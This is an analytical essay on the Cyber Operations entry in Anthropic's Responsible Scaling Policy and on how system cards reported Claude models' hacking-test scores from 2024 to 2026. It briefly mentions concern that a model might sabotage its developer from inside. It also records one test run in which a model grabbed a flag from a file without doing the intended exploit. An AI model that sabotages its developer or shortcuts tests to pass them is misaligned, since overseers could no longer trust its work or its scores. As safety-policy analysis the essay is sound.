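Anthropic withdrew its first provisional threshold in version 2.0 because it considered it too low. Someone who favours waiting to set a threshold can cite this mistake. If a model had reached the threshold early, Anthropic might have had to pause training and build expensive protections that it would later have judged unnecessary.

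The threshold also caused confusion. Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks with others that it considered a stronger test, but did not update the policy, and later said the text had been ambiguous about whether it had to. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of treating the ASL-3 threshold as only an early warning, then withdrew the charge after a commenter argued that the five tasks were only samples from a wider class. A rough cyber threshold might have been just as hard to interpret, since careful readers disagreed about what a numerical pass mark meant.

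Correcting a threshold can also reduce trust in a company. A critic from SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, cited the replacement of this threshold as an example of Anthropic moving from precise definitions to vague ones. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* agreed that the policy had become vaguer, but doubted that the old definitions had been precise. A company that expects such criticism has a reason not to set thresholds early.

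The mistake did little harm, however, because the threshold was too cautious and Claude 3 Opus had not reached it. Anthropic corrected it through the ordinary revision process and published its reason. A developer can raise a threshold that is too low after a false alarm, but a developer with no threshold may discover that it needed one only after releasing the model.

Anthropic also kept the old idea by turning it into the software engineering checkpoint, and it could have given cyber a checkpoint too. For example, it might have promised to publish a cyber threshold, or explain why none was needed, once a model built a working exploit for an unknown flaw without hints. This would have addressed most of Anthropic's concerns, because a checkpoint does not have to commit the company to any particular safeguard. Anthropic's stated reasons do not rule this out, so the precedent supports provisional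 limits more than it supports waiting.

### How Anthropic chose its priorities

Anthropic said it had based its choice of capabilities on:

- research reports that it had commissioned, and public research;
- discussions with experts in the relevant fields;
- input from expert forecasters;
- conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum;
- internal discussions.

This covers both tables together. Anthropic did not say which evidence led it to put cyber operations in the second table rather than the first, and it did not name the reports or the people. The forecasters might, for instance, have expected dangerous cyber ability to arrive later than dangerous CBRN ability. That would have been a good reason to wait, but outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether they did.

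Neither table includes persuasion. In a footnote, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but it thought the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. It therefore did not promise to test models for persuasion, although it did promise to test them for cyber operations and record notable results.

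The difference suggests that Anthropic had to be able to name the dangerous skills before it would commit to anything. It could do this for cyber, though it could not say what level of skill would be too much, but apparently not for persuasion. Making no commitment there is understandable, since a promise to watch for something nobody can define would mean little. The awkward result was that the less Anthropic understood a risk, the less it promised to do about it. For capabilities with a threshold, uncertainty instead favoured stronger safeguards.

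### What Anthropic and its staff said later

When Anthropic announced version 2.0, it presented the two thresholds and argued for more flexibility, but did not mention cyber operations. Critics also paid the entry little attention. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a long and detailed post, gives it one sentence, without comment. In the discussion below the post, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision addressed terminology and the timing and quality of tests, but not cyber.

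In that discussion, the post's author accepted that Anthropic could not yet know which safeguards would work best, and that commitments about procedure might therefore be better than specific ones, but thought that strong procedural commitments would require outside auditors. A commenter who used "we" when discussing Anthropic's commitments replied that no outside body could currently do such an audit. Someone from METR disagreed, saying that AI companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. The question of outside audits matters more for cyber than for the other capabilities because the cyber entry set no threshold or safeguards, so auditors could check only the procedure.

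Only two weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic gave reasons to doubt that it had much time. *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, reports that current models could "already assist on a broad range of cyber offense-related tasks". Anthropic expected the next generation to be more effective because it would be able to plan over long tasks. The paper also points to SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, on which the best score it cites rose from 1.96% to 49% in a year. Helping with many tasks is far less than orchestrating a sophisticated destructive attack, but Anthropic used these results to argue that governments should regulate.

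Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, published in March 2025, gives some support for waiting. It describes models as approaching, and sometimes exceeding, the cybersecurity skills of an undergraduate. Anthropic judged that the models still fell short of the thresholds at which they would substantially raise national security risks. But it had published no such threshold for cyber, and the judgement also covered biology, so it is hard to know what threshold it had in mind for hacking.

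In the same post, also published on LessWrong as *Anthropic progress from our frontier red team*, Anthropic calls 2024 a "zero to one" moment for AI in cybersecurity. It adds that real-world risk depends on more than the model, and lists physical constraints, specialised equipment, human expertise and practical difficulties as barriers. Some of these are much weaker for cyber attacks than for biological weapons, because a cyber attacker needs no laboratory and a model that can automate an intrusion also replaces some of the expertise.

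In 2026, Anthropic explained in its *Responsible scaling policy v3* that it had deliberately left the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined because it was difficult to specify the right safeguards for models still several generations away. That explanation does not fit cyber operations very well, because Anthropic had placed them among the capabilities that might need ASL-3, which it had already defined in detail, and it expected the next generation of models to be better at cyber attacks. Anthropic had also hoped that the policy would act as "an internal forcing function", but an entry with no threshold and no deadline could not force it to strengthen its safeguards.

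## What did the entry oblige Anthropic to do?

While the Cyber Operations entry was in force, Anthropic had to consult cyber experts, test for cyber ability at some point, and record notable results. It also had to consider limiting access to models with advanced cyber skills. It did not have to strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or stop training, regardless of the test results.

### How firmly each clause binds

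The promise to test is the firmest. Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" testing, "including specialized evaluations", so a score on a general coding benchmark would not have been enough. However, it could test either before or after deployment. Testing after release can take into account how people actually use the model, but it comes too late to keep a dangerous model from the public. If attackers have already used the model to find previously unknown flaws, they will still know about those flaws after the company withdraws the model.

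The entry also does not specify which models Anthropic had to test, or how soon. The rules on when to run a full assessment, and on testing versions of a model without safety training, applied only to capabilities that had a threshold, and cyber operations had none. Anthropic could therefore have satisfied the entry by testing the public version of a model, with its refusals intact.

Anthropic also had to document "any salient results alongside our Capability Reports", but it did not define "salient". Low scores presumably do not qualify, although someone setting a threshold would first want to see a series of low but rising scores. "Alongside" is also vague, because it could mean in the report or in a separate file. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and, through summaries, most staff and the public might learn of results included with the report, but perhaps none of them would learn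 of results kept separately. Only a full assessment produced a Capability Report, so a minor model update with a surprising cyber result might have had no report to accompany it.

The clause on experts required only that Anthropic engage with specialists in cyber operations. A single conversation would do, and Anthropic did not have to follow or publish their advice. But the subject was well chosen. The experts were to assess how far models could both "enhance and mitigate" cyber threats, and Anthropic's hope that defenders might benefit enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary depended on the answer.

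Only one clause concerns protection. It required Anthropic to consider tiered access, which gives vetted users abilities that the public does not get, or phased deployment, which starts with a small group of users. Anthropic could have discussed both, rejected them and still complied. The requirement applied only to models with "advanced cyber capabilities", another phrase that Anthropic did not define. Anthropic later restricted some cyber-capable models, but this clause did not require it to. At most, the clause helped by naming suitable measures in advance, so an employee could ask whether anyone had considered them.

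The weakest part is a footnote in which Anthropic said it hoped to publish updates about every six months, so it would not have broken a promise by publishing none.

### Compared with a Capability Threshold

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the AI governance institute GovAI, describes the policy before 2026 as a set of capability levels, each with the mitigations needed to keep risk acceptable. The cyber entry did not follow this pattern, as the table shows.

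| Matter | Cyber Operations entry | How firmly it binds | Capability Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before or after deployment | Firm, but with no deadline | Make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Records | Document "any salient results" | Firm, but Anthropic decides what is salient | Write a Capability Report, share it with the board and the Trust, publish a summary |
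| Experts | Consult cyber experts | Firm, but with no minimum | Seek outside experts' input on the assessment |
| Safeguards | Consider tiered access or phased deployment | Weak | Apply the ASL-3 safeguards required, or interim measures that give the same assurance |
| If safeguards fall short | No duty | None | Withdraw the model, or delete its weights |
| Further training | No duty | None | Pause equally capable models until ASL-3 security is in place |
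| US government | No duty | None | Give notice that the model needs more than ASL-2 |
| Regular updates | Publish about every six months | A hope | Publish a summary with each release |

### A model that chains zero-days

Suppose that in early 2025 Anthropic trains a model that can find several unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and chain them into a working attack without human help. The model is not especially capable at biology or AI research, so it is well below both thresholds in version 2.0.

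Suppose also that Anthropic had turned its cyber definition into a threshold that required both halves of ASL-3. Staff would have had to argue in a Capability Report that the model was far enough below that threshold. They could not have argued this honestly, so Anthropic would have had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could then have released the model only with defences against persistent attempts to misuse the model's hacking skills. It later met this standard for CBRN weapons with classifiers, separate AI models that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. It also ran more powerful classifiers after the exchanges to look for jailbreaks, and exempted some users from the blocking. A cyber version might have blocked most users' requests to build exploit chains while exempting vetted security firms.

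Such a system takes time to build. In the meantime, Anthropic could have sent all questions about security to a weaker model, if this gave the same level of assurance. Among measures that met the safety criteria, it would have picked the one that changed least for customers. If no interim measure worked, it would have had to withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold instead.

Anthropic would also have had to protect the weights to the ASL-3 standard. Until the full protections were ready, it might have kept the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If it could not secure them at all, it would have had to delete them. It could not have trained another model with at least as much effective compute until ASL-3 security was in place. Training could then have resumed even if the deployment safeguards were unfinished. Anthropic would also have had to notify the US government,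 check that the model did not need ASL-4, and review and re-approve the safeguards every year.

Under the actual entry, Anthropic could have released the same model to all its customers with ASL-2 safeguards as soon as it had finished the CBRN and AI research assessments, and tested the model's hacking skills a month later. It would then have had to record the result, which was clearly salient, and consider limiting access. It could then have left the model as it was, begun training a stronger one and told the government nothing. Anthropic would clearly have broken the rules only if it had run no cyber tests, consulted no experts, left the result out of its records or never considered limiting access.

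Anthropic would probably not have been so careless, since a browser attack of this kind would alarm its own security staff. But the staff would have had to stop the release themselves, because the policy would not have.

The policy's deployment rules allowed Anthropic to deploy or store any model far enough from "the existing Capability Thresholds", and the example model meets that condition. One could argue for a stricter reading, based on the policy's central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment is not limited to CBRN weapons and AI research, and the example model might well be capable of such harm. But the specific permission seems to outweigh the general commitment. If staff thought the two passages conflicted, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide which to follow, so the stricter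 reading would bind Anthropic only if one of them accepted it.

### Rules that covered cyber indirectly

Rules written for other purposes would still have given the example model some protection. ASL-2 required refusal training and misuse detection for every model. Anthropic also had to enforce its Usage Policy, which had to restrict, at a minimum, uses that could cause severe risks to humanity's survival or direct and severe harm to individuals. An attack that shut down a hospital would fit that description. When customers fine-tuned a model, Anthropic also filtered their training data for harmful material.

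These rules forbade most of what the entry covered. Under ASL-3, Anthropic would also have had to show that the rules could withstand a determined attacker, but it did not have to do so here.

The ASL-2 Security Standard was weaker still for a model like this one, since it aimed to stop opportunistic thieves. In version 2.0, Anthropic also dropped an earlier ASL-2 commitment to guard against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs and so copies some of its skills. Anthropic's reason was that models under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful Capability Thresholds. That may be a good reason for biology, but the policy set no threshold for cyber operations, so the same reason would apply to any model, however capable in that area.

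The Responsible Scaling Officer had more power to act. His job was to reduce catastrophic risk in any field, so he and the chief executive could have held back the example model or demanded better protection for it. He could also have ordered a comprehensive assessment, but its help would have been limited because it would have covered only whether the model was near the CBRN and AI research thresholds. Anthropic also promised to prepare for emergencies, including severe jailbreaks that might force it to restrict access to a released model. All these powers were available for cyber, but the entry didn't specify when to use them.

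### How versions 2.1 and 2.2 changed the position

In version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, Anthropic kept the entry word for word but changed two rules that affected it.

The first rule, in version 2.0, was that Anthropic had to update its list of thresholds "to consider additional risks that may arise" once a model reached the software engineering checkpoint. The example model would quite likely have reached it, because a model that can chain zero-days alone must be a very good programmer. Anthropic would then have had to review its list, and would have found it hard to ignore cyber operations. Version 2.1 dropped this requirement, and Anthropic did not mention the deletion in its changelog. Anthropic still had to begin testing for "any additional risks" at the checkpoint.

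In the same version, Anthropic promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. This was an uncertain substitute for the old checkpoint rule, because skill at software engineering is closely related to skill at hacking, whereas new safeguards would be introduced because of biology or AI research. The wording is also inconsistent. In the changelog, Anthropic committed to "reconsidering the whole list of Capability Thresholds", but in the policy it only had to add any thresholds for which the new safeguards "would be insufficient". If the policy means ASL-3 safeguards in general, Anthropic had to add a cyber threshold only for abilities too dangerous for ASL-3 to contain, and could leave open the original question of when cyber ability should trigger ASL-3. If it means the safeguards Anthropic actually built, the duty was much broader, because safeguards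 designed to block questions about biology are insufficient for almost any cyber threat.

Anthropic also set its new CBRN threshold before settling the safeguards, as it had done before. It expected the threshold to need ASL-4, which it planned to describe later. It added a general rule that it would describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Under this rule, even if a cyber threshold had no safeguards attached, Anthropic would have had to write them before training or releasing a model like the one in the example.

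In Version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic again left the entry unchanged but narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had covered theft by employees except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights.

Anthropic justified narrowing the standard by considering each of its thresholds. It argued that the danger from CBRN weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft was. For AI research, it worried mostly that a model might sabotage Anthropic from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither applies to cyber. A single hacking group with a stolen copy of the example model could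 run it day and night to find new flaws, and no classifier or account ban would stop it. Employees with access to the weights would be an obvious source of such a copy. A cyber threshold would have obliged Anthropic to consider this threat before it narrowed the standard.

### ASL-3 arrives for another reason

Anthropic upgraded to ASL-3 for the first time later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes the step as a precaution, prompted by concern about CBRN weapons, because the company had not yet determined whether the model needed it. According to Anthropic's longer report on the decision, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some CBRN proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

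The security half of ASL-3 helped with cyber anyway, because its measures work just as well against someone who wants the model for hacking as against someone who wants it for biology. Anthropic used more than 100 controls to protect the weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A large model's weights are so big that copying them through a slow connection would take a thief a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

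But this protection was a side effect of the CBRN threshold. If Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was below that threshold, it might have removed or adjusted the ASL-3 measures, which could have made the model easier to steal even if it was good at cyber attacks. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, did not come near the ASL-3 thresholds, so the policy did not require ASL-3 security for it, whatever its cyber abilities.

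The new deployment measures added almost no protection against cyber misuse. Anthropic said they "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN", and at first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. If a user asked Opus 4 to write an exploit, the ordinary ASL-2 protections would have applied.

By May 2025, the upgrade had given Anthropic a potentially useful process for exempting organisations from some of the classifiers, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had kept to the Usage Policy. This is a form of tiered access, which Anthropic was meant to consider under the cyber entry, so it no longer had to design such a system from scratch.

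### Did the upgrade lead to a review of cyber?

Since version 2.2 was in force, the move to ASL-3 should have triggered the new duty to re-evaluate the thresholds. Anthropic would have had a weak case for claiming an exemption on the grounds that it had adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, without finding that the policy required it. It did check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and said the policy required this check for any model released under ASL-3. The policy states the duty to run that check and the duty to add missing thresholds in the same sentence, so it is hard to see how one could apply without the other.

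There is no sign that the upgrade led Anthropic to publish a review of cyber operations. The announcement does not mention one, and the table of contents of the longer report has no heading for other capabilities. Anthropic lists no review on its page of policy updates, and it did not issue another version of the policy until February 2026, nine months after the upgrade.

Anthropic may still have carried out the duty. It did not have to publish a re-evaluation, and it may have done one internally and decided to change nothing. It could also point to version 2.1, written less than two months before the upgrade, in which it had worked out which capabilities would need more than ASL-3. But that work led to new thresholds only for CBRN weapons and AI research. If Anthropic considered cyber at the same time, it did not explain why the entry should stay as it was.

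### The six-monthly updates

The entry was in force for sixteen months, so updates about every six months would have fallen around April and October 2025. Between October 2024 and the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic recorded two minor revisions of the policy and a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on its updates page, but none of these was devoted to cyber operations.

Some publications elsewhere might count. The March 2025 post on the work of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team came at about the right time, though only part of it was about cyber. The paper on targeted regulation came too early and was mainly an argument to governments.

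System cards are the best candidates, because Anthropic used them to report cyber tests on its new models. It published them when it released a model, which may have been more or less often than every six months. If they count, Anthropic probably did roughly what it had hoped to do. The footnote is attached to the sentence about documenting results, which supports counting them. But the ongoing assessment was meant to work out a threshold, and readers can't tell from a test score how close Anthropic was to choosing one.

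A different footnote in the policy might have been more useful. In it, Anthropic said it expected to post general updates at least every six to twelve months and, where possible, to describe the test results that would show a model was no longer safe to store under ASL-2. It did not limit this to capabilities with a threshold. Such a description for cyber would have served as an informal threshold, and Anthropic could have published it without revising the policy.

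### Criticism of the entry

Hardly anyone criticised this entry in particular. The closest criticism came from IAPS, which reviewed version 1.0, before the entry existed. IAPS asked Anthropic to set separate thresholds for different kinds of misuse, such as "biological misuse" and "cyber misuse", and to say when it would alert the authorities to a risk. In version 2.0, Anthropic met both requests for biology but neither for cyber, since a cyber result could not by itself put a model above ASL-2 or trigger a notice to the government.

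Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, wrote the most detailed early response, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He complained that the decision-making process "isn't much more than CEO and RSO [Responsible Scaling Officer] decide".

The complaint applies more strongly to cyber than to the capabilities he discussed, because cyber had no stated standard for a written case to meet. For a capability with a threshold, the two officers at least had to judge the case against such a standard. They might be too generous, but their staff and board could see what they were supposed to decide.

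Stein-Perlman also asked whether the policy could pass what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic about catastrophic AI risk. A policy passes if it would be good enough for other companies to adopt, including ones that take the risks less seriously than Anthropic does. He thought the new ASL-3 rules were too vague to pass. The cyber entry would surely fail, because a sceptical company could follow every clause and still release the browser-hacking model to the public. Under the CBRN threshold, the company would at least have to argue that its model was safe.

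He was more positive about the plans for ASL-3 that Anthropic had published with the policy. They were not binding, but he thought a company unwilling to make specific commitments should still share its plans. Anthropic could have done the same for cyber, without losing flexibility, by describing the tests it intended to run and the results that would worry it. Instead, it made only a general promise of "specialized evaluations" in the entry.

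Anthropic does not seem to have answered any criticism of the cyber entry itself, perhaps because there was so little. One exchange below Stein-Perlman's post is relevant, though. Stein-Perlman did not believe Anthropic's claim that the gaps in its testing were unlikely to have hidden much of its models' ability. A member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown them crossing. That defence is sensible where a threshold exists, but Anthropic could not have used it for the cyber entry, which had none.

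## How did system cards report cyber results while the entry was in force?

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic described cyber tests in the system cards for its main new models. The first of these cards included no scores, but by September 2025 cyber had its own chapter. The policy set no cyber threshold for a model to pass or fail, so Anthropic could only compare each model with earlier ones and judge how dangerous it was. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving every task Anthropic ran from Cybench, the public test set Anthropic had used most often, so a Cybench score could no longer help show that a model was safe.

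### How to read the scores

A model's answers are partly random, so it may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Testers run each task several times and often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* tries. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single try.

Giving a model more tries raises its score, sometimes by a lot. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task on 10% of tries has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and about a 96% chance in thirty. With a 2% chance per try, its chance over thirty tries is about 45%.

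For this reason, a pass@1 score is not comparable with a pass@30 score. A model that always solves half the tasks in a set and never solves the rest scores 50% however many tries it gets. A model that has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task on any try scores 10% at pass@1 and about 96% at pass@30. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the number of tries, and converting one score into the other would require the success rate on each task.

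The number of tries a test should allow depends on the attack. An attacker who can practise on their own copy of a program may try thirty times, needs only one success, and can usually see when an exploit has worked, whereas a single failure on a live network may alert the defenders. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic preferred the average of many answers to the best one for a set of biology questions, because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. That reasoning mostly does not apply to hacking, so pass@30 is a defensible measure of what a patient attacker could get from a model.

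### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, a week after version 2.0 took effect. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the company tested the model before release on five types of capture-the-flag challenge: web applications, cryptography, reverse engineering, networks, and "pwn", which means breaking into insecure software on a remote server. Anthropic published no scores and reported only that the model had improved on certain types of challenge.

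Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards "in any domain". It is unclear what this meant for cyber, which had no ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic may still have been using the unpublished thresholds of concern from its June tests of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The upgraded model could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Anthropic thought this might help novices run attack scripts, but that anyone who needed this much help would lack the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat. This judgment was reasonable for a model that completed only 14.9% of the tasks in a general test of computer use, compared with 72% for people.

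Cyber scores did not become public until November, when the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes had tested the model before its release and allowed ten tries per task.

The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and had experts rate their difficulty. The model solved 90% of the challenges at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and 36% at the level of an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The best of three comparison models solved 82% and 29% at those levels.

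US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. The upgraded model solved 13 of them (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error and called the findings preliminary, because the institutes had limited time and resources.

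The British institute also had people work alongside the model to measure how little help it needed to finish a task. Because the policy covers models that "enhance" attacks, this test is more relevant to it than a score for the model working alone.

Anthropic began publishing detailed cyber scores under the new policy in February 2025. In a 2026 post about security incidents, it said its cyber evaluations started that month, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench. That cannot be right for cyber tests in general, because Anthropic had already described tests on Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

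### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic wrote that help for cyber attackers could lead to risk, but that it was "currently uncertain about whether such risk crosses the catastrophic threshold in expectation". This uncertainty had kept cyber on the watch list. Anthropic was mainly concerned that unskilled attackers outside government might launch larger attacks, or launch destructive attacks more often.

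The tests were much more detailed than before. Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs, helped design them. Its SOLVE system rates the difficulty of a challenge from 0 to 10. Anthropic called a challenge easy if it scored below 4, which meant less than three hours' work for a person, and medium if it scored from 4 to 6.9, which meant three to five hours. Challenges with higher scores were called hard or expert.

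Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, with between five and thirty tries per task. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 11 and 2 of the same tasks. By type, the new model solved:

- 7 of 8 web challenges;
- 3 of 4 in cryptography;
- 5 of 13 in pwn;
- none of 4 in reverse engineering;
- none of 4 on networks;
- 2 of 3 cyber ranges, with help from special software.

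Anthropic regarded the networks and ranges as the key indicators of catastrophic risk, and the web, cryptography and pwn tasks as signs of lesser dangers such as ransomware. The model failed all four network challenges, but it stole all the target data within five tries on two of the three ranges, which had 25 to 50 machines each. On the ranges, it used Incalmo, a set of tools that handled the low-level steps of an attack. Anthropic wrote in its March 2025 post on the Frontier Red Team's work that models could not yet succeed in this environment by themselves. The model's failure on the network challenges, where it had no such tools, is consistent with that.

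In one pwn challenge scored as a success, the model found the flag in a file and submitted it without exploiting the intended flaw. Anthropic checked some of the successful transcripts for cases like this, which is necessary because automatic scoring counts any correct flag.

Anthropic did not run the hard tasks. It planned to run them if the model could solve medium challenges in networks, pwn and at least one other category, or if experts judged that the model greatly strengthened unskilled attackers. The policy itself lacked a working checkpoint like this. However, this one could only trigger more tests, and Anthropic could drop it without revising the policy.

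Anthropic tested both the public model and a version without the usual safety training, although the cyber entry required neither test. The American and British institutes again tested the model before release. Anthropic used their findings in choosing the model's safety level but did not include their cyber scores in the system card.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved 15 of 34 Cybench challenges at least once, and its predecessor solved 14. Anthropic did not treat these results as important to its assessment. Cybench scores also depend on the set-up, as the same predecessor model scored 41% in this test and 32.5% in the American institute's test.

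### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

By May 2025, Anthropic no longer said it was uncertain whether cyber risk was catastrophic. It wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that the policy "does not stipulate a formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any ASL level" and that cyber required "ongoing assessment". It concluded that the models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain".

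To explain that conclusion, Anthropic informally used "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as labels for levels of hacking ability, though version 2.0 reserved "ASL" for safeguards. A model at "ASL-3" could substantially help unskilled attackers or let elite ones run many more operations. A model at "ASL-4" could substantially help skilled state hackers, for instance by letting a poorly resourced state operate like one of the world's best hacking groups.

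Anthropic also gave figures for the damage cyberattacks cause. The average attack that a large company has to repair costs it millions or tens of millions of dollars, and the direct costs of all attacks total between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. If a model raised that total by a tenth, it would add $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Anthropic could have begun to define a threshold by using an estimate like this to say how large an increase would count as catastrophic, but it did not.

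Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each had thirty tries at each task. In the five main categories, Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 challenges (23 of 29 easy, 5 of 15 medium and 3 of 14 hard), and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Opus 4 also solved two of four network challenges, the first time a Claude model had solved one without special tools. Opus 4 still had Incalmo on the cyber ranges, where Anthropic reported only that it generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

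Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same numbers of solved challenges, but out of 48 rather than 58. Opus 4's success rate was therefore 53% if the total was 58, or 65% if it was 48.

These scores also can't be compared with February's, because Anthropic had added Cybench challenges to the categories, changed the mix of tasks, and revised its estimates of how long people would need. "Easy" now meant less than an hour and a half, not less than three hours. Sonnet 4 solved 2 of 15 medium tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 4 of 13, but given these changes, the lower score doesn't show that Anthropic's models were getting worse at hacking.

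In May, Anthropic also loosened the wording of the closest thing it had to a published pass mark. In February, it had called consistent success on the pwn challenges, particularly a rate near 100% on the easy and medium ones, "a minimum requirement" for a model to give meaningful help with cyber operations. In May, it called consistent success "likely a minimum requirement" and gave no percentage. Opus 4 solved five of seven easy and medium pwn tasks, so it would still have fallen short of the February standard. Anthropic also dropped the February condition for running hard tasks, since those tasks were now part of the ordinary set.

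On Cybench, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 challenges. The American and British institutes tested Opus 4 for cyber risks before release, but the card again includes no scores from those tests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with Pattern Labs, reported that models were advancing towards human-level ability in cyber attacks "in some scenarios" and that Opus had become much better at changing its approach when an attempt failed.

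### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 more lightly in August 2025. The model was a small improvement on Opus 4, and the company did not ask its government partners to test it. The card's cyber section repeated that the policy set no threshold and required ongoing assessment, then said: "As such, we only ran a subset of our evaluations". Anthropic was now treating the lack of a threshold as a reason to test less. This made some sense, because more tests could not have changed the required safeguards, but the entry was meant to gather the evidence from which Anthropic could set a threshold.

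Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges in thirty tries each, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved 16 of the same 35. Without that second figure, Opus 4.1 would have appeared slightly worse at 51%, because the earlier card had given Opus 4 a score of 22 out of 39, or 56%.

The smaller set of tasks cannot explain that drop. Cybench has 40 challenges, and Anthropic had run 39 of them. Switching to any 35 would remove at most five that Opus 4 had solved, leaving it with at least 17 solved. Anthropic must have run the test again or changed the set-up or scoring. A difference of one or two tasks between models means very little unless they were tested together.

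The card's summary placed the model below the ASL-4 thresholds "in all evaluated domains". It listed cyber as one of those domains, though cyber had no ASL-4 threshold.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September, has a chapter on cyber. The company now presented hacking ability as useful for defense as well as a danger. It wanted to help bring about a "defense-dominant" future and had deliberately improved the model at finding and fixing flaws. This training acted on the hope about defensive use expressed in the entry, but it also developed a skill closely related to the one Anthropic had promised to watch.

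The status of cyber under the policy had not changed, but the explanation was fuller. Anthropic said it tracked abilities that were "indicators of advanced risks that may require strengthened security". It worried about more high-consequence attacks by less skilled groups, a dramatic rise in smaller attacks such as ransomware, and stronger attacks by the most sophisticated groups, including states.

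The tests had changed again. One addition was CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. The model receives the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that makes the program crash. If the input also crashes the repaired version, the model has probably found a different flaw. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced more of the described flaws than any earlier Claude model, both with one try and with thirty. In the thirty-try test, each try cost $1.53 on average, or about $46 for all thirty.

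In the thirty-try test, the number of distinct flaws found fell with each model generation. Anthropic thought this was because better models went straight to the described flaw. If so, a lower score was a sign of greater skill, and readers could easily misread it.

On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of 37 challenges in thirty tries. Anthropic measured an improvement of about 20 percentage points, which it called "almost step-like". But under the policy's general measure, the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors and did not need a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic noticed this jump in a single skill only because it ran the cyber tests anyway.

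The 23 private challenges from Irregular were harder. For these, Anthropic reported the average success rate on a single try rather than success within thirty tries. Sonnet 4.5 did best of the models tested but scored near zero on the expert-level tasks.

For the cyber ranges, Anthropic removed the Incalmo tools because its models had improved enough to work with an ordinary command line. It also made success easier. A model now had to obtain at least one critical asset in five tries, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed to take all the target data. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a 30-machine network where all earlier models had failed, but no model obtained anything in five of the nine ranges.

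Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 could not yet "substantially scale cyber-enabled catastrophic events". It also suspected that the tests understated what models could do, since more computation, better supporting software and repeated attempts could raise the scores. The outside tests by the British institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, appear in this card's alignment chapter, not its cyber chapter.

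### Cybench reaches its limit

Anthropic released four more models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before it rewrote the policy in late February 2026. For the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic went back to the layout of the Opus 4 card, with sections on web, cryptography, pwn, reverse engineering, networks and Cybench.

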